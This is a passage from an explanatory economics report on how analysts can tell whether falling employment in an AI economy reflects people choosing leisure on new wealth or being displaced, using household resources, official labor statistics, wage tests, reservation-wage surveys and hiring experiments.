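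The technology analyst Ben Thompson finds it contradictory to assume that AI will dominate everything while property law stays intact, according to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*. He also points out that people found new work when farming needed fewer workers. A commenter on Trammell and Patel's essay argues that AI systems rather than rich families will own the capital, because they will understand new kinds of assets better than humans do.

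Neither objection makes it more likely that many people will stop working by choice. If people find new work, most will still live on wages, and if AIs own the capital, few humans will have gained anything to retire on.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates two of Trammell and Patel's claims: that labor's share of income will go to zero, and that, if it does, a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. The distributional condition concerns what the people leaving work have received, so an analyst can apply it without accepting either claim.

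Chandar expects more people to own capital in the future. As evidence, he mentions that new financial apps have already helped the number of Indian investors grow rapidly.

But new investors may arrive too late for the gains, as the commenter on his essay objected. Suppose a share pays $5 a year and investors want a 5% return, so it costs $100. Then they learn that AI will permanently raise the payment to $20 a year. The price jumps to $400, and whoever owned the share that morning is $300 richer. Someone who buys it that afternoon pays $400 for $20 a year, the same 5% return as before. People who buy shares after the news earn an ordinary return on their savings and get no windfall to retire on.

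The objection is weaker if investors underestimate AI, because later buyers would then also gain when it does better than expected. It is also weaker if AI raises the return that investors can get everywhere. If investors came to expect a 10% return, the same share would cost $200, and each dollar saved would earn twice as much as before. Trammell and Patel allow for this possibility, noting that share prices could fall even as dividends rise. But higher returns help people who have wages to save from, and do little for someone who has already lost a job.

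So far, the American data do not support the hope of wider ownership. In the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, households between the middle and the top tenth held 21.2% of shares and funds in the third quarter of 2002 and 11.6% at the start of 2026. More than half of households own funds, but *Ownership of Mutual Funds and Shareholder Sentiment, 2025* (2025), from the fund industry's association, ICI, attributes the increase since before 2022 to a change in its survey method. This record does not refute Chandar, whose forecast covers about 50 years, but it does mean that an analyst judging a fall in employment today should assume that most of the gains went to people who were already rich.

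### When one person's gain pays for another's exit

People share money within households, so someone can afford to stop working without having gained anything personally. Suppose a couple pool their income and have no investments. She earns $3,000 a month and he earns $2,000. Then AI makes him more productive and his pay doubles to $4,000. His pay arrives whether or not she works, so it affects her decision as unearned income would. If she has the same preferences as the woman in the earlier example, her reservation wage rises from $2,000 to $4,000, which is more than she can earn, so she quits.

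Her exit is an income effect, although nobody received a dividend. Individual records would misclassify her as someone who lost $3,000 a month and gained nothing, so the two-by-two table uses household resources.

With household data, the opposite risk is counting a partner's existing salary as a gain. The bookkeeper who turned down $12 an hour could stay at home because her husband earned a decent salary, but he had earned it all along, and their household had become poorer. The table should record changes in resources, because the level of resources shows only whether a household can bear a loss.

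Pooling can also hide displacement from other statistics. If AI put one partner in many two-earner couples out of work, the share of households with at least one working adult, which Chandar found so stable, would barely change. Some of the other partners might take jobs or work longer hours to make up the lost income. Total employment would then fall by less than the number of people displaced.

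A person who leaves work and lives on a partner's income also becomes dependent on the partner. The woman in the example has an income only while her husband keeps his job, the marriage lasts and he continues to share his pay. If any of these fails, she has to look for work after years away, perhaps in an occupation that AI has since transformed. She would not face the same risk if her income came from a dividend paid to her directly.

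It is hard to find out how couples divide their money. Researchers who estimate wealth from American tax returns usually assume that spouses own everything equally, which overstates how much women hold. A careful analyst would run the check twice, once with the couple's resources pooled and once with only each partner's own, and report separately the exits that look voluntary only when resources are pooled.

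Parents support adult children in a similar way. In 2025, 49% of Americans under 30 lived with a parent, up from 37% in 2019, according to the Federal Reserve, and 47% of those aged 18 to 29 had received help with an expense from someone outside their household in the past year. Some of these young people may be benefiting from their parents' stock market gains, while others may have moved home because they couldn't find a job. If a 24-year-old loses his job and moves in with wealthy parents, his household's income multiplies, so he would seem to be one of the people who gained. To avoid this mistake, the analyst should define each person's household as it was before they stopped working, and count parents' help separately, whether or not they share a home.

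## Reading official statistics on people who are not working

Records that link people's wealth to their work can take years to appear, so most judgments about a fall in employment begin with official monthly statistics. In the United States, these come mainly from the Current Population Survey, in which interviewers ask people in about 60,000 households whether they work, whether they are looking for work and, if not, why. The survey has no category for people who chose leisure or people whom AI displaced, and each of its categories captures only some of these exits.

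### What the American categories measure

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* classifies anyone who did at least one hour of paid work in the survey week as employed. People without a job are unemployed if they were available for work and took an active step to find it, such as applying for a job, in the past four weeks. People waiting for an employer to recall them from a temporary layoff also count as unemployed. Everyone else is outside the labor force, including people who only read job advertisements.

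The table adds counts for July 2026 from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

| Category | Who belongs to it | Millions, July 2026 | Exits it catches | Exits it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job losers (unemployed) | People looking for work after losing a job or finishing a temporary one, or awaiting recall | 3.3 | Layoffs followed by a search | Layoffs after which the person stopped looking |
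| Job leavers (unemployed) | People who quit and immediately began looking | 0.8 | Quits over poor pay or conditions | People who quit and want no other job |
| New entrants and reentrants (unemployed) | People looking for a first job, or looking again after time away | 2.9 | People whom nobody will hire | Graduates who stay in school because hiring is weak |
| Part-time for economic reasons (employed) | People who worked under 35 hours because of slack work or a lack of full-time jobs | 4.8 | Unwanted cuts in hours | A cut from 50 hours to 36 |
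| Discouraged | People who want a job, are available and looked in the past year, but stopped because they expect to find nothing | 0.5 | Displaced people who gave up recently | Displaced people who gave up long ago |
| Other marginally attached | The same, except that they stopped looking for reasons such as illness, family or school | 1.3 | Displaced people who then had another reason to pause | The same |
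| All who want a job now | Everyone outside the labor force who wants a job, including the two groups above | 5.9 | Most people who still regret not working | Displaced people who have stopped wanting a job |
| Do not want a job | Everyone else outside the labor force | 100.3 | Chosen leisure, along with study, care and illness | None, but it also includes displaced people who gave up |

The unemployment rate leaves out people who have chosen leisure, because unemployed people are by definition available for work and nearly all of them are looking for it. It also leaves out displaced people who have stopped searching, so it can fall when more of them stop. For example, Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026 while employers cut jobs, because people left the labor force.

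The Bureau's broadest rate, U-6, adds marginally attached people and involuntary part-timers to the unemployed, and divides the total by the labor force plus the marginally attached. For July 2026 that is (6.9 + 1.8 + 4.8) / (169.1 + 1.8), or 7.9%, compared with an official unemployment rate of 4.1%. But U-6 excludes about four million people who wanted a job and either had not looked in the past year or were not available. If AI displaced many people who then gave up looking, U-6 would rise at first, then fall again once their last job search was more than a year old.

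The number of discouraged workers is too small to be a reliable measure of displacement. It went from 503,000 in July 2026 to 394,000 in September and 451,000 in October, without seasonal adjustment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Not in Labor Force* (2026). About one adult in 600 is counted as discouraged, so a sample of 60,000 households probably contains at most 200 of them. The count also depends heavily on the survey questions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (1998) explains that respondents could once give several reasons for not looking for work, and that any reason other than discouragement took precedence. After a redesign, interviewers asked for the main reason and asked directly whether the person could take a job, and only people who had looked for work in the past year could be counted as discouraged.

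The category of people who want a job is larger, but the question used to define it does not mention a wage. Interviewers ask, "Do you currently want a job, either full or part time?" The woman with $1,000 a month of unearned income whose pay fell from $3,000 to $900 might say yes, thinking of her old job, or no, thinking of the jobs she could get now. If she says no, she is counted in the same category as a shareholder who retired early. The Bureau also infers some people's answers from what they said elsewhere in the interview.

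Retirement figures are similarly ambiguous because they rely on how people describe themselves. A man who lost his job at 61 and gave up looking for work after six months may call himself retired, and so may a man who quit because his shares had doubled. The number of retired people also grows as the population ages, even if nobody changes the age at which they plan to retire.

Part-time work could be the best measure of a chosen reduction in hours. If people were using new wealth to work less, the number working part-time for noneconomic reasons should rise from its July level of 22.8 million. But this category includes people whose job has a full-time week of under 35 hours. If employers cut the standard week to three days and reduced pay to match, many workers who wanted their old hours could be counted in it. The figures might then not distinguish the happy three-day week Tabarrok describes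 from an unwanted one.

Other countries define these categories differently. Canada counts people as unemployed even if their only job search was looking at advertisements. The European Union requires unemployed people to be able to start work within two weeks, while the United States requires them to have been available during the survey week. The EU also publishes a count of people who are available for work but not looking for it. This count doesn't require a job search in the past year, so it includes people who gave up long ago, whom the American marginally attached category excludes. Comparing changes over time within one country is safer than comparing levels between countries.

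### Asking people whether they lost a job

Every second January, the Current Population Survey includes a Displaced Worker Supplement, which also reaches displaced people who have stopped looking for work. Interviewers ask everyone aged 20 and over whether they lost or left a job in the past three calendar years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work for them, or abolished their position or shift. Because the question covers leaving a job as well as losing one, it can include someone who quit shortly before the office closed.

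The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports that, by this measure, 7.4 million people were displaced between 2023 and 2025, up from 6.3 million between 2021 and 2023. In January 2026, 13.1% of the 7.4 million, or nearly a million people, were outside the labor force. Among those who had held the lost job for at least three years, the share outside the labor force was 9% at ages 25 to 54, 21% at 55 to 64 and 49% at 65 and over. Many of the older people would probably describe themselves as retired, and some may have been glad to stop working.

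The supplement also records earnings losses among people who found new work, which the employment rate does not reflect. Of the long-tenured workers who had lost one full-time job and had another by January 2026, about 49% earned at least as much as before. Two years earlier the figure was 62%.

But the supplement has large gaps. It leaves out the self-employed, so a freelance copywriter like Kimberly Harrington would not count as displaced if her clients switched to software. It also leaves out people who never got a first job and people who quit because their pay fell. The results arrive months after the survey, and interviewers do not ask whether AI was the cause.

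In the first eight months of 2026, employers cited AI in announcing 116,175 job cuts, about 22% of all announced cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cut Announcement Report* (2026). That is about 14,500 a month, while American employers lay off or discharge about 1.8 million people in a typical month, most of them without a public announcement. The announcements are weak evidence of AI's effect on jobs, because some firms may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may cut jobs because of AI without mentioning it.

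### Quits, layoffs and missing hires

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey*, a separate survey of employers, counts hires and separations. It describes quits as generally voluntary separations that the employee initiates, and layoffs and discharges as involuntary ones that the employer initiates. In June 2026 employers reported 5.3 million hires, 3.2 million quits and 1.8 million layoffs and discharges (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Job Openings and Labor Turnover*, 2026).

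Many people quit to take another job rather than to stop working, which is why quits usually rise when jobs are plentiful. The survey does not follow people after they leave, so a rise in quits could mean that people are retiring on their dividends or that they are moving to employers that pay better.

Employers can also use quits to shrink their staff. Faberman and Nagypál (2008) found in *Quits, Worker Recruitment, and Firm Growth* that quits matter most at firms that are shrinking slowly. A firm that wants 5% fewer staff can often wait for people to leave and not replace them. Every departure is then voluntary, even though the firm has eliminated the jobs.

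Suppose an occupation employs 100,000 people. Each year 15,000 of them retire or move to other work, and employers hire 15,000 replacements. Then AI lets employers manage with fewer people, and they hire only 5,000. Employment in the occupation falls by 10% in a year without any layoffs or any change in the number of quits and retirements. The loss falls on the 10,000 people who would otherwise have been hired. Some of them will be unemployed new entrants, while others will stay in school or take worse jobs. None of them will appear in the Displaced Worker Supplement, because they had no job to lose. The slowdown in entry-level hiring that Chandar and his coauthors found could displace people in this way.

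Hires can also fall because too few people apply. Job openings help to distinguish this from a fall in demand for workers. If people no longer want to work, vacancies should rise and stay open longer. If employers no longer want staff, they should advertise fewer jobs. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 openings rose in fields vulnerable to AI while hiring and layoff rates held steady. This does not fit a sudden collapse in demand for those workers. Openings are an imperfect guide, though, because posting a job costs little and some firms are in no hurry to fill the jobs they advertise.

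### Is a quit just a layoff by another name?

Whether a job ends in a quit or a layoff can depend only on whether the firm cuts the worker's pay, as in the earlier example of an employee whose value to her firm falls to $900 a month. The economist Kenneth McLaughlin built a general theory on this idea in *A Theory of Quits and Layoffs with Efficient Turnover* (1991), showing that both quits and layoffs can occur even if workers and firms never end a job worth keeping.

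The argument depends on a job's joint surplus, which is the total that the employee and the firm gain from it. Suppose an employee's reservation wage is $1,000 a month and her work is worth $3,500 to the firm. At a wage of $3,000, she gains $2,000 and the firm gains $500, so their joint surplus is $2,500. The wage divides this surplus but doesn't change its size. If her value to the firm drops to $900, the joint surplus is −$100, and no wage would make both sides want to continue. The job should end, and whether it ends in a quit or a layoff depends only on who acts first.

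Suppose instead that the value of her work drops to $1,500. The joint surplus is still $500, so both sides would be better off if she stayed at, say, $1,250. In McLaughlin's theory, they agree on a pay cut and she stays. If the firm cannot or will not cut her pay, it dismisses her and the surplus is lost. Rigid pay can also cause wasteful quits. If a dividend raises her reservation wage to $3,200 while her work is still worth $3,500, she leaves her $3,000 job, although a raise to $3,300 would have suited both sides. In *A Theory of Labor Markets with Inefficient Turnover*, jobs end in both these ways when pay moves too far out of line with a worker's productivity.

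An employer and employee may fail to renegotiate partly because neither can verify what the job is worth to the other. An employer who says an employee's work has lost half its value may be telling the truth or trying to save money. *The Excess Sensitivity of Layoffs and Quits to Demand* attributes excessive layoffs in bad times and excessive quits in good times to this kind of bargaining problem.

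In *General Productivity Growth in a Theory of Quits and Layoffs* (1990), McLaughlin found that his model fitted differences in quits and layoffs between groups and over the business cycle that theories of rigid pay could not explain, although a formal test rejected one of its predictions. The model's central claim was hard to test because no one could observe the joint surplus directly.

In *Marginal Jobs and Job Surplus*, Jäger, Schoefer and Zweimüller (2022) tested this using a change in Austrian unemployment benefits. In 1988 the government extended benefits from 30 weeks to 209 weeks for workers aged 50 and over in certain regions. Even people who quit could claim them after a four-week wait, so leaving a job became much more attractive. The government abruptly ended the program in 1993. The researchers compared eligible men with slightly younger men in the same regions and with men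 of the same ages elsewhere. They excluded the steel industry because its troubles had prompted the program.

Over the five years, 51.7% of the jobs held by eligible men ended, compared with an estimated 40.8% without the program. The extra separations amounted to 18.5% of the jobs that would otherwise have survived. If workers and firms end jobs only when the joint surplus disappears, the extra jobs that ended must have been those with the least surplus. The eligible men still employed in 1993 should then have held unusually secure jobs. In the simplest version of the theory, none of those jobs should have ended until the comparison group had lost 18.5% of its own.

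In fact, the two groups lost jobs at identical rates after 1993. Jäger and colleagues conclude that the program had not weeded out the jobs with the least joint surplus, and they think rigid pay is the best explanation. The benefits led men to leave if they gained little from their jobs, even if their employers gained a lot. Many of the remaining jobs were worth little to the employer and so were still vulnerable to the next fall in demand. The theory could still hold if job values changed so much within a year that weak and strong jobs became thoroughly mixed, but the researchers consider that implausible.

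Their sample consisted of older men, most of whom had been in their jobs for years, and they warn against applying the result to all separations. Still, the result gives some reason to take the labels seriously. If pay is rigid, a rise in layoffs suggests that jobs have become less valuable to employers, and a rise in quits suggests that workers' alternatives have improved or their jobs have worsened. Layoffs could still do harm even if McLaughlin's theory were right. He calls a separation efficient if no wage could have saved the job, but the employee whose value fell to $900 has still lost most of her earning power.

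### What wages can reveal

Wages help distinguish voluntary from involuntary withdrawal when the labels are ambiguous. As Acemoglu and Restrepo's robot study illustrated, weaker demand for labor lowers both employment and wages, whereas a smaller supply lowers employment but raises wages.

A little algebra shows how much can be inferred. Let *e* be the percentage change in employment and *w* the percentage change in wages, after inflation and compared with their usual trend. Suppose a 1% rise in wages leads people to supply ε% more labor and employers to demand η% less. If *D* is the shift in demand and *S* the shift in supply, both in percent, then

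*e* = *D* − η*w* and *e* = *S* + ε*w*,

which gives

*D* = *e* + η*w* and *S* = *e* − ε*w*.

If employment and wages both fall, *D* must be negative whatever the values of ε and η, so demand has weakened, but *S* could be negative too. If employment falls while wages rise, supply must have shrunk, but demand may have shrunk as well.

An analyst needs estimates of ε and η to divide the fall between the two causes. The part due to demand is ε*D*/(ε + η). Suppose employment falls by 3% and wages by 2%, and η is 1.

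| Response of labor supply to wages (ε) | Fall in employment due to demand | Fall in employment due to supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 | 3.0% | 0.0% |

If people respond weakly to pay, a 2% wage cut cannot have led many of them to stop working, so most of those who left must have had another reason. If they respond strongly, the wage cut could account for everyone who left.

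Statistical models apply the same logic to monthly data. In *Measuring Labor Supply and Demand Shocks during COVID-19*, Brinca, Duarte and Faria-e-Castro (2021) estimated such a model using hours worked and real wages in each sector of the US economy. The model predicts each month's hours and wages from earlier months and treats its errors as the result of unexpected shifts in labor supply and demand. To separate the two, the researchers assumed that employers want less labor when wages rise and workers offer more, and they combined plausible ranges for these responses with the data. They attributed two-thirds of the drop in the growth of total hours in March and April 2020 to supply.

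To check the result, Brinca and colleagues compared their estimates with the share of jobs in each sector that people could do from home. Labor supply had fallen less in sectors where that share was higher, as one would expect in a lockdown. They also found large falls in labor demand in sectors such as manufacturing that lockdowns should not have affected directly.

The definition of supply in this work matters as much as the two-thirds figure for judging whether withdrawal was voluntary. Slides on an earlier version, *Measuring Labor Demand and Supply Shocks during COVID-19* (2020), list lockdowns and health risks among the causes of a fall in supply. A waiter whose restaurant had to close by law had not chosen leisure. A model of this kind would also count illness, lower immigration and a shortage of childcare as reductions in supply. A fall in supply therefore rules out displacement as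 the only explanation, but an analyst still has to show that people stopped working because they had become richer.

### When the wage test misleads

The formula's most serious weakness is that it assumes everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one, which can be false because employers are slow to cut pay. Suppose demand falls by 3%, employers dismiss 3% of their workers, and wages do not move. With ε at 0.5 and η at 1, the formula attributes one percentage point of the fall in employment to demand and two to supply, although all of it came from demand. Researchers can detect this mistake using the survey categories, since unemployment and the number of people who want a job should rise if employers are rationing jobs. Pay offered to new hires may also move sooner than the pay of existing staff.

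Average wages can also rise because low-paid people have lost their jobs. If a firm with 50 workers on $20 an hour and 50 on $40 dismisses 20 of the lower-paid workers, its average pay rises from $30 to $32.50. Employment has fallen by 20% and average pay has risen by 8%, as could happen if the supply of labor shrank, but nobody has had a raise. US average hourly earnings jumped in April 2020 largely for this reason. The same effect within sectors could have led Brinca and colleagues to attribute too much of the lost work to supply. Comparing workers with the same skills, or following the same people's pay over time, again avoids the problem.

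Labor supply and demand can also fall together, as they might if AI generated large dividends and replaced workers in the same years. If each falls by 3%, employment falls by 3% and wages do not change. The same happens if demand alone falls by 3% and pay is frozen, so we cannot use wages to tell the two cases apart.

Analysts also have to adjust pay for inflation. According to Rainey, hourly pay in the United States rose by 3% in the year to November 2026 while prices rose by 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought slightly less than it had a year earlier.

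### Comparing jobs that AI can and cannot do

National figures combine occupations where AI reduces the need for workers with occupations where it raises their pay. Many researchers therefore compare occupations exposed to AI with those that are not. If employment falls by 6% in the exposed group and 2% in the other, the difference is four percentage points. Changes that affect both groups equally, such as a payment to every citizen or a rise in interest rates that slows all hiring, do not alter this difference. If pay in the exposed occupations also falls relative to the others, the natural explanation is weaker demand for those workers.

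The comparison doesn't explain the 2% fall that both groups share. Some of it could be people choosing leisure, and some could be displacement that spread from one group to the other. Translators who lose their clients may apply for jobs in care homes, pushing down wages there and discouraging other applicants. The difference between the groups would then understate the total harm.

How far the harm spreads depends on how easily people can change jobs. For *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) had GPT-4o judge which of 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations AI could perform. It chose about a third, concentrated in occupations that use similar skills, so people whose jobs AI threatens may find that the obvious alternatives are threatened too. In Fan's model, about 40% of a relative fall in demand turns into lower relative wages, and workers recover only about a fifth of their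 lost pay by changing occupation. These results come from a model rather than from data on firms that adopted AI, but they suggest that comparing employment alone could miss much of the damage, because people stay in exposed jobs and earn less.

A relative fall in employment in occupations exposed to AI also does not prove that people were displaced. AI can do many of the tasks of managers and professionals, who are also more likely than cleaners or waiters to own shares. If a stock market boom led some of them to retire early, employment in exposed occupations would fall compared with the rest. Relative wages in those occupations should then rise, whereas displacement should lower them, so the comparison needs data on pay as well as employment.

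### Which indicators support which reading

| Indicator | Supports chosen leisure | Supports displacement | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People outside the labor force | More say they do not want a job | More say they want one, or have given up looking | The question mentions no wage |
| Part-time work | Rises for noneconomic reasons | Rises because of slack work or a lack of full-time jobs | A shorter standard week can hide unwanted cuts |
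| Displaced Worker Supplement | Few people who left work report losing a job | Many do | Omits the self-employed and people never hired |
| Quits and layoffs | Quits rise and quitters stop working | Layoffs rise | Most data do not follow people after they quit |
| Hires and openings | Hires fall while openings rise | Hires and openings both fall | Firms may advertise jobs they are slow to fill |
| Pay of comparable workers | Rises relative to trend | Falls relative to trend | Employers are slow to cut pay |
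| Exposed compared with unexposed occupations | Employment falls by similar amounts in both, or relative pay rises in exposed jobs | Employment and pay both fall in exposed jobs relative to others | Displaced workers move into the comparison group |

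## Using surveys and job offers to find out who would work

Official surveys don't mention pay when they ask people whether they want a job, so someone who would work for $15 an hour but not for $12 can be put in the same category as someone who would refuse $100. Economists can tell these people apart by asking what wage they would accept, or by offering them real jobs at different wages. A less direct method is to hire workers away from a labor market and see whether others take their places.

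### The reservation raise

Mui and Schoefer (2019), in *Reservation Raises*, asked adults of every employment status for the lowest pay they would work for. They divide this reservation wage by the person's potential wage, or by their actual wage if they have a job, and call the result the reservation raise. The bookkeeper who would work for $15 an hour has a reservation raise of 0.6 when she can earn $25, so she wants to work. When she can earn only $12, it is 1.25, so she would need a 25% raise.

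Their American survey covered 2,071 adults in the spring of 2019, and a German one covered about 3,500 later that year. About 82% of the Americans and 70% of the Germans gave usable answers. The American questions depended on the person's situation:

- Employed people imagined a choice between an unpaid month off and a month of work at reduced pay, with their normal salary afterward. They said how large the cut would have to be for them to take the month off.
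- Unemployed people imagined that they had found the kind of job they wanted, starting in a month. They could start at once if they accepted lower pay for the first month, and they said how large a cut would make them wait.
- People outside the labor force imagined the job offers they could realistically get. They named the smallest signing bonus that would make them accept one and work for at least a month.

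Someone who would take the month off if pay fell by 20% has a reservation raise of 0.8. Someone who would need a bonus of half a month's salary to work that month has a reservation raise of 1.5. The German interviewers asked for amounts of money instead of percentages, and Mui and Schoefer calculated the reservation raises from the answers.

Mui and Schoefer turn the answers into a labor supply curve by ordering people from the lowest reservation raise to the highest. If every wage rose by 10%, the people who wanted to work would be those with a reservation raise of 1.1 or less. Counting them at each possible wage change gives the whole curve.

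Many people are close to indifferent between working and not working. A 1% raise would bring 2.26% of American adults into work. Since 60.7% already had jobs, employment would grow by 2.26/60.7, or 3.7%, which is an elasticity of 3.7. The elasticity in Germany is 2.9. Larger raises give lower elasticities because, after the first small raise, few people close to indifferent are left to bring in. A 10% raise gives an elasticity of about 1.0 in the United States and 0.4 in Germany, and a 17% raise gives 0.6 in the United States. That last figure is not far from the 0.42 that other economists calculated from a year in which Iceland charged no income tax.

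Pay cuts have a larger effect than raises. In Germany, a 10% cut would lead about 12% of workers to stop working for the month. The American response is also larger for cuts, but the 2021 version of the paper gives two elasticities for a 10% cut, 1.7 in the text and 3.7 in a table.

These elasticities should not go into the earlier formula for dividing a fall in employment between supply and demand. In that example, wages fell by 2% and employment by 3%, but with a supply elasticity of 3, the wage cut alone would explain a 6% fall in employment. The survey asked about a single month, and skipping a month when pay is low is very different from giving up a career because pay has fallen permanently. Even for temporary changes, an elasticity above 3 is high. Elminejad, Havranek and Horvath (2021) collected 723 estimates from 36 studies and found an average of 0.5, which they attribute entirely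 to biases in how researchers produce and publish estimates.

Stated willingness to work is also only loosely related to who has a job. An earlier version of Mui and Schoefer's *The Aggregate Labor Supply Curve at the Extensive Margin* (2019) compared people's reservation raises with their employment status and found an imperfect match. Some people may want work but be unable to get it, while others may have answered carelessly or changed their minds.

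The survey has a more serious flaw for anyone studying displacement. Before asking Americans outside the labor force about a bonus, it told them, "Currently you would likely not take such jobs." They could answer only with a bonus, so all their reservation raises were above one. No employed or unemployed person could have a reservation raise above one, because the survey let them answer only with a pay cut. The share of Americans who appear willing to work at current pay therefore equals the labor force participation rate, regardless of what people want. The German questionnaire also told inactive people that they would probably refuse the job.

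This matters less for Mui and Schoefer, who wanted to find the shape of the curve. But this questionnaire would count every displaced person who had given up looking as unwilling to work at the going wage.

### Questions for people who have left work

A survey about AI could avoid the problem by asking everyone without a job the same questions, whether or not they are looking:

1. What was your monthly take-home pay in your last regular job?
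2. What monthly pay could you realistically get now, in a job that suits your skills?
3. What is the lowest monthly pay at which you would take such a job, if it would last at least a year?
4. Would you take your last job back at its old pay, adjusted for the rise in prices since then?
5. How much has your household's income from sources other than work changed since you left?
6. Has anything else changed that affects whether you can work, such as your health or a relative's?

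Interviewers have to accept a lower answer to the third question than to the second. The fourth question separates people whose pay fell too low from people who would no longer work even at their old pay. Interviewers can't ask exactly the same question of someone who never had a job, but they could ask whether that person would accept what beginners in their field earned two years ago.

Suppose ten people who have recently left work give these answers. None of them is looking for a job.

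| Person | Old monthly pay | Pay available now, if hired | Lowest acceptable pay | Reservation raise | Would take old job back? | Change in unearned income | Main reason for being out of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3,000 | $3,000 | $2,100 | 0.70 | Yes | None | No job offered |
| B | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,000 | 0.80 | Yes | None | No job offered |
| C | $4,000 | $3,000 | $2,700 | 0.90 | Yes | None | No job offered |
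| D | $3,000 | $900 | $1,000 | 1.11 | Yes | None | Lower wage |
| E | $4,000 | $2,000 | $2,500 | 1.25 | Yes | None | Lower wage |
| F | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 | 1.50 | Yes | None | Lower wage |
| G | $3,000 | $900 | $2,500 | 2.78 | Yes | +$1,500 | Lower wage |
| H | $3,000 | $3,000 | $4,000 | 1.33 | No | +$3,000 | Higher unearned income |
| I | $4,000 | $2,000 | $5,000 | 2.50 | No | +$4,000 | Higher unearned income |
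| J | $3,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 | 2.00 | No | None | Caring for a sick father |

Anyone with a reservation raise of one or less would work at the pay available now, so A, B and C are out of work because nobody has offered them a job. This includes C because she would accept her potential pay even though it has fallen by a quarter. Four of the other seven (D, E, F and G) would go back at their old pay, so the fall in wages explains why they aren't working. H, I and J would refuse even their old pay. H and I have much more unearned income than before. J does not, and his reason for not working is unrelated to AI.

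Only two of the ten stopped working because they had become richer, but seven have a reservation raise above one. An analyst using that measure alone might wrongly report that 70% had chosen not to work.

Refusing the old job at the old pay is also evidence about welfare. H could have both her old job and her new dividends, which would be better than her life before the dividends. She prefers the dividends without the job, so she must be better off than she was. This argument works only if nothing else has changed. J also refuses his old job, but he is worse off because his father became ill.

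Accepting the old job does not prove that someone is worse off than before. G would return at $3,000, but she is better off, like the woman in the earlier example whose dividend outweighed the same pay cut.

Some people have more than one reason to stop working, each enough on its own. Person I's potential pay has halved, and he might have quit over that even without his $4,000. An analyst could ask him what he would have accepted before he got the money, but people are bad at judging what they would have done in different circumstances, so it is more honest to report such cases separately.

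Adding the survey to an existing one would be cheap. The New York Fed already asks Americans every four months for the lowest wage they would accept in a new job, and the average reached a record $84,762 in March 2026. The Fed would need to add the questions about potential pay and the old job, and survey enough people without work to analyze them separately.

### Hiring workers away to see who replaces them

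Researchers can also detect rationing without relying on what people say they would do. *Labor Rationing* (Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani, 2021) studies casual laborers in villages in Odisha, India. It counts a worker as rationed if he would prefer a job at the going wage to whatever he is doing and employers would find him worth hiring at that wage.

Between 2014 and 2018, researchers recruited men from 60 villages for temporary manufacturing jobs outside their villages. The jobs lasted two to four weeks and paid at least the going wage. The researchers hired an average of 24% of the male labor force in 30 randomly chosen villages, and between one and five men in each of the other 30. They then compared wages and employment between the two groups of villages, excluding the jobs they had created.

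For example, if ten men want work in a village with five jobs, half of them are employed. If researchers hire away four of the ten, six men remain for the same five jobs. Employers can still fill every job without raising pay, and the employment rate among the remaining men rises from 50% to 83%.

Suppose a quarter of the labor force leaves. If everyone who wanted a job at the going wage already had one, employers would have to raise pay to attract people who had preferred to do something else, and they would hire fewer workers at the higher wage. So if others fill all the jobs and wages stay the same, at least a quarter of the labor force must have wanted work at that wage without having it.

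Breza and colleagues ran the experiment at different times of year but avoided the two busiest months, August and December. They call months with above-median employment "semi-peak" and the others "lean".

| Effect of hiring away about a quarter of the men | Lean months | Semi-peak months |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage in the village | No detectable change | Rose by 5.0% |
| Total wage employment in the village | No detectable change | Fell by 22% |
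| Wage employment of men who signed up but stayed behind | Rose by 38% | No detectable change |

The villages, then, had a large hidden surplus of willing workers in lean months but not in busier ones, when each day of work that the researchers created reduced work within the village by 0.28 days. The low employment rate could easily have looked like a preference for other activities, since 89% of the men who signed up but stayed behind had a household business.

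Many of those businesses were a substitute for a job. In lean months, self-employment among these men fell by 24% when wage work became available. In a rich country, a laid-off translator who delivers food may be in a similar position. The American survey counts her as employed, so a survey of displacement should also cover people who have moved into worse work.

Wages could also have stayed unchanged because a large group of men were exactly indifferent between working and not working at the going wage. Such men would fill the vacancies without a raise and would gain nothing from being hired. Breza and colleagues reject this explanation because a separate experiment in the same districts found that a 10% pay cut reduced the share of workers who accepted a job from 26% to 18%, a substantial drop but far short of the total refusal expected from indifferent workers.

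A small wage rise might also have gone undetected, since their data allow for a rise of up to 1.9% in lean months. But for a raise that small to explain the extra work, the elasticity of labor supply would have to be at least 6.5. Even Mui and Schoefer's American respondents' answers imply an elasticity of only 3.7 for a 1% raise, and less for larger ones.

The experiment also provides a rare check on survey questions. Under the standard question, people could report wanting work and finding none only for days when they did nothing else. In lean months, this measure did not change detectably when the researchers hired men away. The researchers also asked men whether they would have accepted a job at the prevailing wage on each day, including days when they worked for themselves. The share of days on which men had no wage job but said they would have accepted one fell by 7.0 percentage points,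 close to the 5.4-point rise in actual employment.

The second question measured change well but levels poorly. Men without the outside jobs said they would have accepted work on 58% of days in lean months, on top of the 14.5% of days when they had it. The total, 72.5%, is more than the 60% of days they had said they wanted to work. A survey about AI should therefore rely more on how answers change over time, or differ between occupations, than on the share who say yes in any one month.

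### Do people do what they say they would?

Mas and Pallais (2019), in *Labor Supply and the Value of Non-Work Time*, put similar choices to people applying for real jobs. In 2017 they advertised one-month, work-from-home positions in telephone interviewing and data entry. Each applicant chose between two versions of the job that differed in hourly pay and by five hours of work a week. Applicants knew that, if hired, they would get the version they had chosen.

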